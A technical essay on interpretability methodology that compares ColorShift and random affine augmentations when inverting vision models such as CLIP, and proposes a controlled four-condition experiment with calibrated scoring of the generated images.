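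The conjecture also doesn't explain why ColorShift would reduce noise. The weights 1 and −1 describe an edge, but they also describe one period of the finest possible noise pattern, and offsets cancel for both. If zero-sum weights were the only factor, ColorShift would protect pixel noise as well as edges.

A more likely explanation is that the noise that fools a network may depend on exactly which rectified units are on across many layers. A new colour offset changes that set, so noise that works for one draw may fail for the next, and the contributions from different draws may partly cancel. Every draw would reinforce a shape that the network recognises in many colours. One could test this by comparing gradients from different colour draws on the same image. If the explanation is right, the gradients should be more similar in coarse structure than in fine noise.

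A network's sensitivity to the factor $\sigma$ also depends on its training. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) compared an ordinary ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, with a robust version trained to resist adversarial examples. Multiplying an image's pixel values by a constant changes its brightness. The overall level and spread of the logits seemed to encode this brightness in the robust network, and the effect was less pronounced in the ordinary one. ColorShift may therefore act differently on the two kinds of network, which matters because most published tests of its effect used a robust one.

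### Testing ColorShift against total variation

Ghiasi and colleagues wanted an inversion method that needed no tuning. They note in their slides that the loss of DeepInversion, a well-known 2020 method, has four weights to set. The weights apply to the class score, total variation, the size of the pixel values, and a term that compares the network's internal statistics with those stored during training. The last term requires batch normalisation layers, which vision transformers lack. The other weights may need changing whenever the model changes.

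Ghiasi and colleagues inverted the class "ATM" (a cash machine) in a robust ResNet-50 at six weights of the total variation penalty, with and without ColorShift. The logarithm of the weight ran from −9 to −4 in whole steps, so the largest weight was about 150 times the smallest if the logarithms are natural, and more if they are base 10. The images showed a trade-off between noise and blur without ColorShift, but stayed similar at every weight with it.

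This is the most direct published evidence that ColorShift stabilises the optimisation, and a gradient 1.18 times longer could not explain stability over such a wide range. But the evidence is a row of images for one class, which readers must compare by eye. Ghiasi and colleagues also used a robust model, to make the effects of each augmentation easy to see, and they say that robust models are easier to invert.

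Their sampling of the random colours also differs from the averaging derived above. In these demonstrations they changed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only when the optimised patch grew, so each stage of the optimisation ran with fixed colour settings and a whole run included few changes. The last setting may have tinted the finished image. In their later work on vision transformers, Ghiasi and colleagues drew new colours at each of 400 steps for eight copies of the image, or 3,200 sets of factors and offsets.

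They also left out input normalisation in the total variation test, and note that this acts like ColorShift. The reason is simple algebra. If $z$ is a normalised red value, the raw value is

$$0.229\,z+0.485,$$

which has the form of ColorShift with $\sigma=0.229$ and $\mu=-0.485$. A network that expects $z$ but receives the raw value is seeing a low-contrast, shifted version of the image it was trained on.

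The missing normalisation applies the same change at every step, so an optimiser with unlimited pixel values can compensate for it. ColorShift, however, keeps changing, so no single correction works for every draw. In the total variation test, even the images without ColorShift had gone through a constant colour shift. The test therefore compared a constant shift with one that occasionally changed, and it may not show how ColorShift would affect an ordinary network with its normal preprocessing.

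### How strong the shift should be, and how many copies to use

The general form of ColorShift draws $\mu$ from $U(-\alpha,\alpha)$ and $\sigma$ from $e^{U(-\beta,\beta)}$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the offsets, and setting $\beta$ to zero removes the random factors. Ghiasi and colleagues tested different values of both and used 1 as the default for each.

In the two-pixel example, $\alpha$ affects only the unit that responds to average colour. The random factor affects both units, and it would affect the edge unit more if that unit had a threshold. Suppose the edge unit responds only to differences above 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the lowest factor reduces a difference of 0.2 to 0.07, and the unit switches off. Only a difference above 0.27 stays over the threshold in every draw. A large $\beta$ could therefore favour strong contrast in the finished image, even for a unit that responds well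 to faint edges.

Ghiasi and colleagues tested ensemble size by inverting the class "tugboat" in the robust ResNet-50 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 shifted copies. Larger ensembles gave slightly better images. The gain is probably small because the optimisation already averages over many draws across its steps when the colours change often. Doubling the number of copies also roughly doubles the computation at each step, so running more steps may be a better use of the same computation.

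### Comparisons with other augmentations

In Appendix A.5, Ghiasi and colleagues compared ColorShift by eye with horizontal flips, random resized crops, colour jitter and greyscale conversion, and kept ColorShift for their method. They applied colour jitter at the same strengths that Kazemi and colleagues later used on CLIP, so the comparison is relevant to choosing between ColorShift and colour jitter.

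The appendix does not settle the choice between ColorShift and random affine transforms. Resized crops cover part of what an affine recipe does, but the appendix includes no tests of rotation, and its only measure of quality is how the images look.

Greyscale removes colour differences completely. If ColorShift helped only by making the optimiser rely less on colour, greyscale should help about as much. Measuring how much each one helps could therefore test the conjecture about structure and colour.

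The numerical results are for the complete method, Plug-In Inversion, which adds two ways of controlling the layout. Centering starts with a small patch in the middle and extends it outwards with random noise. Zoom starts with a low-resolution image and enlarges it in stages. Ghiasi and colleagues compared Plug-In Inversion with DeepDream, which instead penalises large pixel values and total variation. They inverted ViT B-32, a vision transformer, and ResMLP 36, a network built mainly from fully connected layers.

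| Model inverted | Method | Top-1 accuracy | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32 | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 28.17 |
| ViT B-32 | DeepDream | 35.2% | 2.72 |
| ResMLP 36 | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 6.79 |
| ResMLP 36 | DeepDream | 51.3% | 3.27 |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of inverted images for which a classifier's first choice is the intended class. The Inception score also depends on a classifier's predictions:

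$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's prediction for one image, $p(y)$ is the average prediction over all images, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the first differs from the second. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. It is 1 when every image gets the same prediction.

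Plug-In Inversion did far better than DeepDream on the vision transformer. On ResMLP, its Inception score was about twice DeepDream's, but its accuracy was 2.1 percentage points lower. Neither measure compares the colours with those of real photographs, so an image can score well even if no real object has its colours.

These numbers don't show how much ColorShift contributed. Ghiasi and colleagues found that without centering, recognisable parts scattered towards the edges, and without zoom the object split apart there. Fixing either problem could raise accuracy even if the colours never changed. Measuring ColorShift's contribution would require rerunning the whole method with only that transform turned off. DeepDream's scores may also depend on how well its penalty weights suited each model.

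### Later ablations leave the colour question open

No ablation study from 2025 or 2026 appears to remove ColorShift to measure its contribution. The closest concerns MACO, a method by Fel and colleagues that fixes how much of each spatial frequency the image contains and optimises how those frequencies are arranged. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the effects of removing MACO's random crops and then its random noise, in tests on FlexiViT, a vision transformer.

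Removing the crops raised the target logit from 5.05 to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. The images also became less like photographs. Their Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, rose from 208 to 299 without the crops and to 325 without the crops or noise. In the older method of Olah and colleagues, removing all the augmentations raised the logit from 3.22 to 12.4 and the distance from 259 to 313.

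Augmentation therefore made the images more natural but lowered their activation. It is unclear whether ColorShift involves the same trade-off, because the colours it produces are unnatural and none of these tests included it.

*Referee Can Play* (2024) compared augmentations for generating images from captions by inverting a vision-language model. Its basic set contained random affine transforms, perspective changes, colour jitter, erased patches and noise. Adding flips or resized crops made the transformed images match their captions less well, as measured by the model BLIP-2. Many of the captions described several objects, so a flip or a crop could change the meaning. Colour jitter was present in every version, so the experiment could not show its effect.

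Some recent recipes, such as *SALVE*, avoid the issue by using only spatial transforms. *VITAL* (2025) uses jitter and matches the network's internal responses to those produced by 50 real photographs. The photographs might bring in natural colours, which would create the same ambiguity as a learned prior.

### The colours become unreadable

ColorShift tends to give an image and a recoloured version of it similar average scores on the objective. For example, multiplying the green channel of a finished image by 1.5 turns the orange pixel from earlier into yellow, (0.80, 0.75, 0.20). The software draws the logarithm of $\sigma$ uniformly from a range 2 units wide, and multiplying the channel by 1.5 is equivalent to shifting that range by only 0.41. About 80 per cent of the draws for the orange image are therefore matched by an equally likely draw for the yellow image that gives the network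 exactly the same input. Only the other 20 per cent can make the two images' average scores differ. The final colour may then depend largely on the starting noise, the particular draws and the optimiser.

Colour shifts are less likely to undermine claims about shapes and textures. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues, 2025) applied Ghiasi and colleagues' vision transformer technique to CLIP and four other models. It described CLIP's late units as responding to patterns of recognisable things and those of another model, DINOv2, as responding to complex abstract shapes. Neither description depends on a particular colour, though the transform might still affect which shapes appear.

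Some colour relationships within an image also survive. If the top has a higher blue value than the bottom, it keeps the higher value in every draw. An image might therefore support the claim that a unit prefers more blue above than below, but it would be weak evidence that the unit prefers a blue sky to a violet one.

The lost information can be important because units differ in how much their responses depend on colour. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) shows that some neurons respond to the same shape in any colour and others respond only to certain colours. ColorShift favours images that activate the neuron in many colours for both kinds of neuron, so it could make a colour-sensitive neuron appear insensitive to colour.

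Whole models also differ in how they handle colour. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) compared ViT, a vision transformer for classification, with DETR, a transformer for object detection. The researchers recoloured objects in photographs and reconstructed the images from each model's internal activations. The false colours remained visible in reconstructions from every stage of ViT but faded in those from DETR. Recolouring whole photographs also lowered ViT's accuracy but left DETR's unchanged. Inversion with ColorShift would tend to hide this difference, but recolouring photographs shows it without any activation maximisation.

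ColorShift can also produce images that wrongly suggest a finding about colour. Fel and colleagues saw phantom objects in images from a vision transformer and took them as a sign of hue invariance, meaning that the model recognises an object whatever its hue. Their MACO recipe used crops and noise, so it did not favour images that still produce a high activation when their hues change. ColorShift does favour such images, so drawing the same conclusion from them would be unsafe.

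Colours remain untrustworthy even with ColorShift turned off. For example, Nguyen and colleagues reported unnatural colours in 2016. Penalising extreme pixel values did not fix the overall colour balance. Starting from an average of real training images improved it, but some of the colour then came from those images.

Colour jitter causes the same problem to a lesser degree. When hue can change by up to 36 degrees either way, the orange and yellow pixels above, which are 25 degrees apart, share about 65 per cent of their possible hues, while orange and blue share none. An image made with this jitter can therefore be some evidence that a unit prefers orange to blue, but only weak evidence that it prefers orange to yellow. With ColorShift at its default strength, even the preference for orange over blue needs support from recoloured photographs.

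## Setting up a fair comparison of the two

Comparing a published ColorShift image with a published affine one reveals little about the two transforms, because the images' recipes also differ in noise, penalties, image size and number of steps. Any of these could change what appears in the image.

### Three recipes side by side

The same researchers can change many settings from one study to the next. Hamid Kazemi and Tom Goldstein, for example, worked on all three recipes below. Ghiasi and colleagues designed Plug-In Inversion for class labels. For features inside vision transformers, Ghiasi and colleagues kept its jitter, ColorShift and ensembling but added noise and a penalty. Kazemi and colleagues then replaced ColorShift when they inverted CLIP.

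| | Plug-In Inversion | Transformer recipe | CLIP recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Class score | One feature, summed over all patches | Similarity to a prompt |
| Spatial transforms | Jitter | Jitter of up to 32 pixels | Rotation up to 30°, shift up to 10% of the width, scaling from 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Colour transforms | ColorShift | ColorShift | Colour jitter: 0.4 for brightness, contrast and saturation, 0.1 for hue |
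| Added noise | None | Gaussian, with standard deviation falling from 0.5 to 0 | Gaussian, with probability 0.5 |
| Penalties | None | TV, weight 0.00005 | TV and L1, weights not given |
| Copies per step | Up to 32 | 8 | Not given |
| Steps | 2,800, in seven stages | 400 | 3,400 |
| Image size | Grows from a quarter of the final width | Constant | 64, then 128, then 224 pixels |
| Learning rate | 0.01, decaying within each stage | 0.1, decaying to 0 | 0.1 |

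(The L1 penalty adds up the absolute pixel values, so it discourages extreme ones.)

Both ColorShift recipes also move the image, and the affine recipe also changes its colours slightly. On an image 224 pixels wide, the transformer recipe can move the image by up to 32 pixels, compared with 22 for the affine recipe. Only the affine recipe rotates and scales the image.

Plug-In Inversion draws one positional shift per step and applies it to every copy, but gives each copy its own colours. A step with 32 copies therefore averages over 32 colour settings but only one position. Kazemi and colleagues draw a separate transform for each copy.

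The recipes also apply TV differently, with the transformer recipe penalising the transformed copies and the CLIP recipe penalising the image itself. ColorShift increases the differences between neighbouring pixels by 18 per cent on average, so turning it off in the transformer recipe would also weaken the penalty by about 15 per cent. A controlled comparison should apply penalties to the untransformed image throughout.

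### State the finding so that it could turn out false

Findings from inverted images are often descriptions. For example, Kazemi and colleagues noticed enlarged ears in the image for "an interested person" and took them to imply careful listening. A second image with ordinary ears would not clearly contradict this, because the description does not specify how often the ears should be large, or compared with what.

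A testable version might be that, across 100 seeds, ears are larger relative to the head in images for "an interested person" than in images for "a person". The second prompt matters because a recipe might enlarge everyone's ears, in which case both sets of images will change together and the difference will disappear.

The same approach works for their observation that CLIP conveys jumping by blurring the jumper. Total variation and interpolation can blur any image, so blur in one image is weak evidence. The claim should rest on a comparison between images of a person jumping in a park and a person standing in one, both generated with the same recipe.

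The claim should also specify the smallest difference that would count and the range of prompts it covers. A claim about emotions in general needs to be tested on several emotions, even if the researcher runs many seeds for one of them. Writing this down before making any images prevents the researcher from adjusting the claim to fit the results.

### Sort the finding by what each transform disturbs

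A finding can disappear under a transform simply because the transform hides the property being tested. For example, if a preference for red disappears under ColorShift, we learn almost nothing about the model. The table shows which failures would be worth investigating. It treats ColorShift as a colour change alone, without the jitter that published recipes add.

| What the finding concerns | Disturbed by random affine? | Disturbed by ColorShift? | Informative failure |
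|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Hardly | Strongly | Under affine |
| Orientation | Strongly | Hardly | Under ColorShift |
| Position in the frame | Strongly | Hardly | Under ColorShift |
| Size | Strongly | Hardly | Under ColorShift |
| Object identity | Usually not | Usually not | Under either |
| Association between concepts | Indirectly | Indirectly | Under either, after checking the visual cue |
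| Difference between models | Depends on the models | Depends on the models | Under either, if optimisation worked for both models |

These are starting points, because how exposed a claim is to a transform also depends on the transform's range and the claim's precision. Rotation of up to 30 degrees blurs the difference between a line at 40 degrees and one at 50, but it does not turn a vertical line into a horizontal one. A shift of 10 per cent cannot move an object from the far left of the frame to the far right.

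The transform usually preserves object identity, but some objects differ mainly in a property that it changes. A lemon and a lime have similar shapes, so ColorShift could remove most of what distinguishes them.

Associations need more care because people recognise them through visible cues. Suppose images for "a nurse" show women under affine transforms but not under ColorShift. The model's association might depend on the recipe, or the labelling software might rely on the colour of hair or clothing. Recolouring photographs of people and labelling them again would help separate these explanations.

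Two models may appear to differ only because the transform suits one better than the other. Affine transforms, for example, produced noisy images in ViLT. A difference between models should therefore hold under several augmentation recipes, and each model should reach a good activation under all of them.

A finding can also survive the change because the augmentation favours it. Random rotation favours images that suggest a unit ignores orientation, just as ColorShift favours images that suggest it ignores hue. A claim that a unit ignores orientation therefore needs a test without random rotation, preferably one that measures the unit's response to rotated photographs.

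### When colour carries the meaning

Medical images show why a general ranking of transforms would be misleading. Pathologists usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns much of the surrounding material pink. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made images for nine classes of colorectal tissue by maximising the class scores of a vision transformer trained on slides stained this way.

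Four pathologists then labelled real scans and generated images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement), fell from 0.75 on the scans to 0.31 on the generated images. They had particular trouble telling the stroma, the connective tissue around a tumour, from smooth muscle. Gustav and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both tissues stain a similar pink and contain spindle-shaped cells.

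Gustav and colleagues mention colour jitter, flips and rotation only for training the classifier. For the visualisations, they describe 8,192 steps on an image stored as a set of spatial frequencies, with no random transforms. The study therefore uses neither an affine nor a ColorShift recipe, and augmentation during optimisation cannot explain the confusion between stroma and muscle.

Adding ColorShift would probably make that confusion worse, since it would remove the stain as a reliable clue, so a failure would be expected and uninformative. The training jitter changed brightness, contrast and saturation but not hue, so ColorShift would also give the classifier colours far from those in its training data. A claim about cell shape would be a fairer test, provided the pathologists judged shape separately from tissue type.

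Rotation is less risky here, because a tissue sample has no natural upright position and the classifier saw random rotations in training. Scaling is riskier because it could make small and large cells harder to tell apart. Each pixel in these patches covers half a micrometre, so a nucleus 8 micrometres across is 16 pixels wide, but with the CLIP recipe's scaling range it could appear anywhere from 11 to 19 pixels wide. A pathologist might therefore allow full rotation, keep the scaling range narrow and leave the colours alone.

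Gustav and colleagues argue that similar cancers overlap because the tissue is difficult to classify, not because of the visualisation, since experts also disagreed more about real images of those cancers. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why agreement fell so far for generated images of the same nine tissue classes. Different transforms might recover some of the lost agreement. Gustav and colleagues call for robustness checks across starting images and optimisation settings.

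### Run four cells

The basic experiment has four versions: neither transform, affine only, ColorShift only, and both. Everything else stays the same, including the model, prompts, number of copies, steps and image sizes. Comparing just the affine-only and ColorShift-only versions would show whether the results differ, but not which transform caused the difference.

Ghiasi and colleagues published a design close to this one, combining zoom, centering and ColorShift in various ways for the class "dipper", a bird, on an ordinary ResNet-50. But they showed images for only that class, gave no scores, and did not include random rotation and scaling as factors.

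Let $y$ be the size of the finding in each cell, such as the percentage of images that show an association. The effect of adding ColorShift without affine transforms is $y_{\text{colour}}-y_{\text{neither}}$. With affine transforms already present, it is $y_{\text{both}}-y_{\text{affine}}$. The interaction is the difference between the two:

$$(y_{\text{both}}-y_{\text{affine}})-(y_{\text{colour}}-y_{\text{neither}}).$$

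Suppose an association appears in 60 per cent of images with neither transform, 90 per cent with affine, 85 per cent with ColorShift and 88 per cent with both. ColorShift raises the rate by 25 points on its own but lowers it by 2 when added to affine transforms, so the interaction is −27 points. This would suggest that either transform can make the association visible, perhaps by suppressing noise, and that adding the second makes little difference. If the rate were 90 per cent with affine alone and 60 per cent in the other three conditions, ColorShift would be cancelling something that affine transforms produce. That would be a reason to doubt the finding, unless it concerns colour.

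The cleanest choice is to treat positional jitter as part of the affine transform and leave it out of the ColorShift cell. Colour jitter should be absent from all four cells, since it would add a mild colour change to the affine cell. Without positional jitter, the cell with neither transform may produce only noise, even with a TV penalty and a schedule that starts at low resolution. If a pilot run shows this, the researcher can add the same small positional jitter to every cell, and the affine factor then tests rotation, scaling and larger shifts.

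The four cells compare transforms, not published recipes. To learn whether a published result depends on its recipe, the researcher should also run that recipe exactly as published. If the original result does not reappear in that run, the four cells cannot be used to explain it.

The affine transform should come first, then ColorShift, then noise, wherever these operations occur. If ColorShift came first, the padding in the rotated image's corners would keep its colour while the picture's colours changed, creating a new colour edge at every step. Noise should come last because ColorShift would otherwise multiply it. At its default strength, ColorShift could change a noise standard deviation of 0.5 to anything between 0.18 and 1.36.

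For each prompt and seed, all four cells should start from the same noise. The researcher can then compare images in matched sets of four, which removes some of the variation from the starting point. The benefit depends on how much the starting noise influences the final image, so it may be small in a long optimisation.

Software often draws all its random numbers from one stream, so turning ColorShift on uses extra numbers and changes every later rotation. Using separate streams for the starting noise, affine transforms, colours and added noise avoids this. The affine cell and the cell with both transforms then get the same rotations.

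### Tune every cell equally

Keeping every setting identical can still be unfair. In the earlier total variation (TV) test, only the images without ColorShift depended heavily on the TV weight, so a weight chosen at random would favour ColorShift.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the structure of the recipe but tune the TV weight and learning rate separately in each cell. Every cell should get the same number of attempts on the same tuning prompts, and none of those prompts should appear in the main experiment. For example, four TV weights and three learning rates give 12 combinations. Rerunning the main experiment on a small sample with one common setting would show whether the separate tuning caused any of the differences.

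The criterion for choosing a setting needs to be independent of the finding being tested. Someone testing whether CLIP associates a profession with men should not choose the setting that produces the clearest images of men. Highest activation is also a poor criterion, because meaningless noise can produce high activation too. One alternative is to tune the setting on prompts for ordinary objects and pick the one whose images a separate model most often recognises.

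Equal tuning matters for comparisons between models too. Ramtoula and colleagues used the transformer recipe on several models with a TV weight of 0.0005, ten times the original value. They set the learning rate to 1.0 for CLIP and MAE (a model trained to fill in missing parts of images) but 0.1 for the others. Different models may need different rates, but when late CLIP units show recognisable things and late DINOv2 units show abstract shapes, the learning rate could be part of the reason. Running both models at both rates would show whether it is.

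### Record the activation without transforms

Each finished image should go through the model once with every transform switched off. The resulting score helps to explain why a finding is missing from an image. If the score is low, the optimisation may have failed. A high score is evidence against the finding, because the image scores well without it.

A score means little without something to compare it with. The starting noise gives a lower reference point, and photographs that match the prompt give a realistic one. Scores from different models are not directly comparable, so each model needs its own reference points. Since an image that looks like noise can score very well, the researcher needs a separate check that the image shows something recognisable.

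Scoring every image under the transforms from the other cells can also help explain differences between the images. For example, the affine images may show an association that the ColorShift images don't. If the affine images also score well under random colours, ColorShift did not rule out the association, and the optimiser just found another solution. If they score badly, the association may depend on specific colours.

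This check takes little compute. For 4,000 images, 64 draws from each of the three transformed cells require 768,000 passes through the model. Optimising the images with the transformer recipe takes 12.8 million passes, each of which also needs a gradient.

The researcher should set the cutoff for a failed run in advance and report how many images fail in each cell, because dropping failures without reporting them could create a false result. For example, if images of women failed more often under one transform, removing the failures would make that cell look more male.

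### Add a model with random weights

Some patterns come from the architecture or the recipe, not from anything the model learned. To check for this, Ramtoula and colleagues also visualised a vision transformer with randomly initialised weights and the same ViT-B/16 architecture as most of their trained models. They chose neurons at random in both the untrained and trained models. A pattern that appears only with trained weights is more likely to reflect learning.

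Their control used a single recipe, which included ColorShift. A comparison of transforms needs the control in all four cells, because each transform may add its own artifacts. For example, rotation might produce round shapes or dark corners, and ColorShift saturated patches.

For CLIP, the simplest version uses an image encoder with random weights and keeps the trained text encoder. The prompt still supplies a target embedding, but the image encoder hasn't learned to link that target to any picture. Any feature that recurs across prompts must therefore come from the recipe, the architecture or the starting noise.

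The control can also reveal a bias in the scoring. A classifier that has to choose between "man" and "woman" will choose one even for an unrecognisable image. If it labelled 90 per cent of the random model's images "man", a high share of "man" labels for the trained model's images would be weaker evidence about the trained model, particularly if many of those images were unclear.

But a random model is unlikely to produce recognisable people, so it cannot show how often men would appear if CLIP did not associate them with the profession. A neutral prompt such as "a person", used with the trained model and the same recipe, is a better comparison for this purpose because it shows which gender appears when the prompt includes no profession.

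### What the design costs

Ten prompts, four cells and 100 seeds give

$$10\times4\times100=4{,}000$$

images. One hundred seeds per prompt matches the number of images that Kazemi and colleagues made for each prompt when they counted how often a result occurred. Ghiasi and colleagues report that each visualisation took at most 90 seconds on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card released in 2018. At that rate, the experiment takes at most 360,000 seconds, or 100 GPU-hours. The runs are independent, so ten such cards could finish in ten hours.

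The controls add much less compute. Trying 12 settings in each cell, with five tuning prompts and two seeds, requires 480 images and up to 12 GPU-hours. A random-weight control with ten seeds per prompt requires another 400 images and up to 10 GPU-hours. This brings the total to about 122 GPU-hours.

The CLIP recipe runs 8.5 times as many steps as the transformer recipe, so generating the 4,000 images with eight copies per step could take 850 GPU-hours. Its early stages use smaller images, but this saves little time if the software enlarges every copy to the encoder's usual input size.

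Plug-In Inversion with 32 copies needs 89,600 passes per image, 28 times as many as the transformer recipe. Its smaller early patches reduce the number of pixels it processes by about 55 per cent. If the time per pass is proportional to the number of pixels, the experiment would take roughly 1,300 GPU-hours on the same card.

Given these figures, a pilot is worthwhile. With the transformer recipe, ten seeds per prompt take only 400 images and 10 GPU-hours, which is enough to reveal a cell that produces only noise. If the full design still needs too much compute, what to cut should depend on the claim being tested. Testing a claim about one prompt takes many seeds, but for a claim about professions in general, 40 prompts with 25 seeds each would be more useful than 10 prompts with 100.

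## Measuring whether the finding survives

Researchers can score what each image shows using human raters, a classifier, embedding similarity, or a perceptual distance, which estimates how different two images look to a person. Any of these scores can change when only an image's colours or geometry change, so a difference between affine and ColorShift images may come from the scorer rather than the model under study.

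### What each scorer measures

| Scorer | What it measures | How colour can move the score | How geometry can move the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | What a viewer recognises | Odd colours hide cues and give away the recipe | Tilted or repeated fragments are hard to name |
| Independent classifier | Which label from a fixed list fits best | Unfamiliar colours can favour one label | Unusual sizes and angles can do the same |
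| Embedding similarity | Closeness to a text or another image | The embedding depends on colour as well as content | It also depends on size, angle and layout |
| Perceptual distance | Visual difference between two images | Recolouring counts as a difference | A tiny shift can count as a large difference |

Human judgement is the natural reference, because most of these findings begin with someone looking at an image. *VITAL* gave 58 participants three tasks. They rated how well an image matched a given class name, rated how well a neuron's image matched the photographs that activate it, and described an image without seeing a label. The first task is the most biased, since the name gives away the answer. *VITAL* then used a text encoder to measure how close each description was to the true class name. That works for telling a candle from a zebra, but "man" and "woman" are probably close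 together in a text embedding. For a claim about gender, it is more useful to have participants choose between "man", "woman" and "can't tell".

Raters should not know the prompt, the recipe or the hypothesis. ColorShift makes this difficult because garish colours can reveal which recipe produced an image. If the claim does not concern colour, showing every image in greyscale helps.

People also find it hard to give consistent similarity scores to pairs of images. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) therefore uses relative judgements, asking people to pick the odd one out of three images on a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. For this problem, a rater can do the same task with two affine images from different seeds and one ColorShift image, all in greyscale, and pick the one whose content differs. If the recipe makes no difference, raters will pick the ColorShift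 image about a third of the time.

A classifier takes far fewer resources, but it has to be a different network from the one under study. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) explains that meaningless pixel patterns can get high accuracy from the network that the optimiser used. In *VITAL*, DeepInversion images made from DenseNet121, a convolutional network, got 100 per cent accuracy from DenseNet121 but 10 per cent from CLIP. CLIP scored 71 per cent on real photographs that DenseNet121 had classified correctly, so 71 per cent is the realistic ceiling for CLIP here.

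Patterns that fool one network can also fool a separate one. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, studied attacks that try to reconstruct faces from a classifier's private training data. Three other classifiers accepted 74, 89 and 98 per cent of the reconstructions that did not resemble the target person as that person, but accepted fewer than 1 per cent of photographs of unrelated people. Ho and colleagues expect this to happen most when the two networks share training data and a task.

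CLIP inversion carries the same risk. Kazemi and colleagues inverted one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and used another, ViT-B/32, to label the images as men or women. Their labels may still be right, because many of the CLIP images show recognisable people, whereas Ho and colleagues deliberately selected failed reconstructions. But a scorer from outside the CLIP family would be safer.

A bad scorer can also reverse a comparison. In the face study, the usual classifier rated attacks on a ResNet18 about 12 percentage points more successful than attacks on MaxViT, a vision transformer. Gemini 2.0, a multimodal language model that Ho and colleagues used as a replacement judge, rated the MaxViT attacks 2 points more successful. They had first checked Gemini on real photographs, where it found a match in 94 per cent of same-person pairs and 4 per cent of different-person pairs. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer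 more than three quarters of the time, so a researcher who uses a model as judge should count refusals in each cell.

Two reasonable scorers can give different results on the same pictures. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) compared CLIP with DeepFace, a face-analysis package, on 140 people cropped from generated images of doctors. Judging by the reported precision and recall, DeepFace labelled 13 of them female and CLIP about 33. Their labels matched on 84 per cent of the crops, which the researchers took as a sign that CLIP is largely unbiased. But switching from DeepFace to CLIP raises the share labelled female from 9 to 24 per cent, a bigger change than many augmentation effects a researcher might want to detect.

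### Embeddings and perceptual distances

Embedding similarity, the same cosine score that guides CLIP inversion, needs no fixed list of labels. But an embedding can change even when the image's content does not. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (Dahal, Murad and Rahimi, 2025) applied nine transforms to 13,312 photographs and measured how far each moved the embedding of CLIP ViT-B/32. Heavy noise moved it most. Blur, erased blocks and colour jitter also moved it noticeably, as did a combined shift, scaling and rotation. Changes of brightness and contrast, horizontal flips and elastic distortion had the least effect.

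Colour jitter and the brightness-and-contrast transform both used a strength of 0.2, but only colour jitter also changed saturation and hue. Those two changes probably explain much of colour jitter's larger effect, which is a reason for caution when scoring ColorShift images with CLIP.

These results are not enough to calculate a correction factor. Dahal and colleagues report the shifts as plots and rankings. Their abstract lists perspective changes among the most disruptive transforms, but one passage of their results lists them among the mildest. They did not test ColorShift, and their rotations stopped at 15 degrees, half the range of the CLIP recipe.

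The choice of embedding also matters. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether a generated scene was the same as an original. Among the high-level measures, DreamSim, which was trained on human forced choices, was the clearest predictor of their judgements. CLIP similarity predicted "same" judgements only when the scene was generated from the places where that viewer had looked, not from random places. DreamSim may therefore be a better default for comparing two images, though the study did not test garish or optimised ones.

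When a score compares images with text, the wording of the text determines what the score measures. *DEXTER* (2025) scores images by whether CLIP places them closer to "Good photo of a [CLASS]" or "Bad photo of a [CLASS]". Both prompts name the class, so the score mixes content with image quality, and ColorShift could lower it by making a recognisable object ugly. Prompts that differ only in the content being tested, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", avoid this problem.

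Perceptual distances are the least suitable measures for comparing recipes. LPIPS, a widely used perceptual distance, compares a network's internal responses to two images. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes a test in which viewers chose which of two images was closer to a reference. Moving an image by one pixel didn't change any viewer's choice, but it reversed the ranking by LPIPS and by MS-SSIM, an older measure of local structure. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) measured the effect of such shifts on a benchmark of barely visible differences between images 64 pixels wide. A shift of 2 pixels lowered the scores of two traditional metrics by about 18 points and those of two versions of LPIPS by 7 and 3 points.

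Two images optimised from different noise rarely show an object in the same place, so the perceptual distance between them will be large whatever they depict. Perceptual distance is more useful for checking whether a small change to the visualisation procedure altered an image that started from the same seed.

### Calibrating a scorer on photographs

Calibration measures how much a score changes when the content of an image stays the same. The researcher takes photographs of known content, gives them the colours or geometry of the generated images, and scores them before and after the change. For a claim about gender, a few hundred photographs each of men and women would be enough.

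The photographs should match the finished images, which have not themselves gone through the random transforms. For colour, suppose one channel of a photograph has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the same channel of a ColorShift image has mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$. Then

$$x'=\frac{S}{s}\,(x-m)+M$$

gives the photograph the same overall colour balance. This has the form of ColorShift, with a chosen factor and offset instead of random ones. For geometry, the researcher can measure the angles and sizes of objects in a sample of generated images and tilt or shrink the photographs to match. Applying the full random transforms to the photographs as well gives a harsher test.

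The result can correct a rate. Suppose the scorer labels a fraction $a$ of men and a fraction $b$ of women as "man". If the true share of men is $p$, the scorer will report $q=ap+b(1-p)$, so

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

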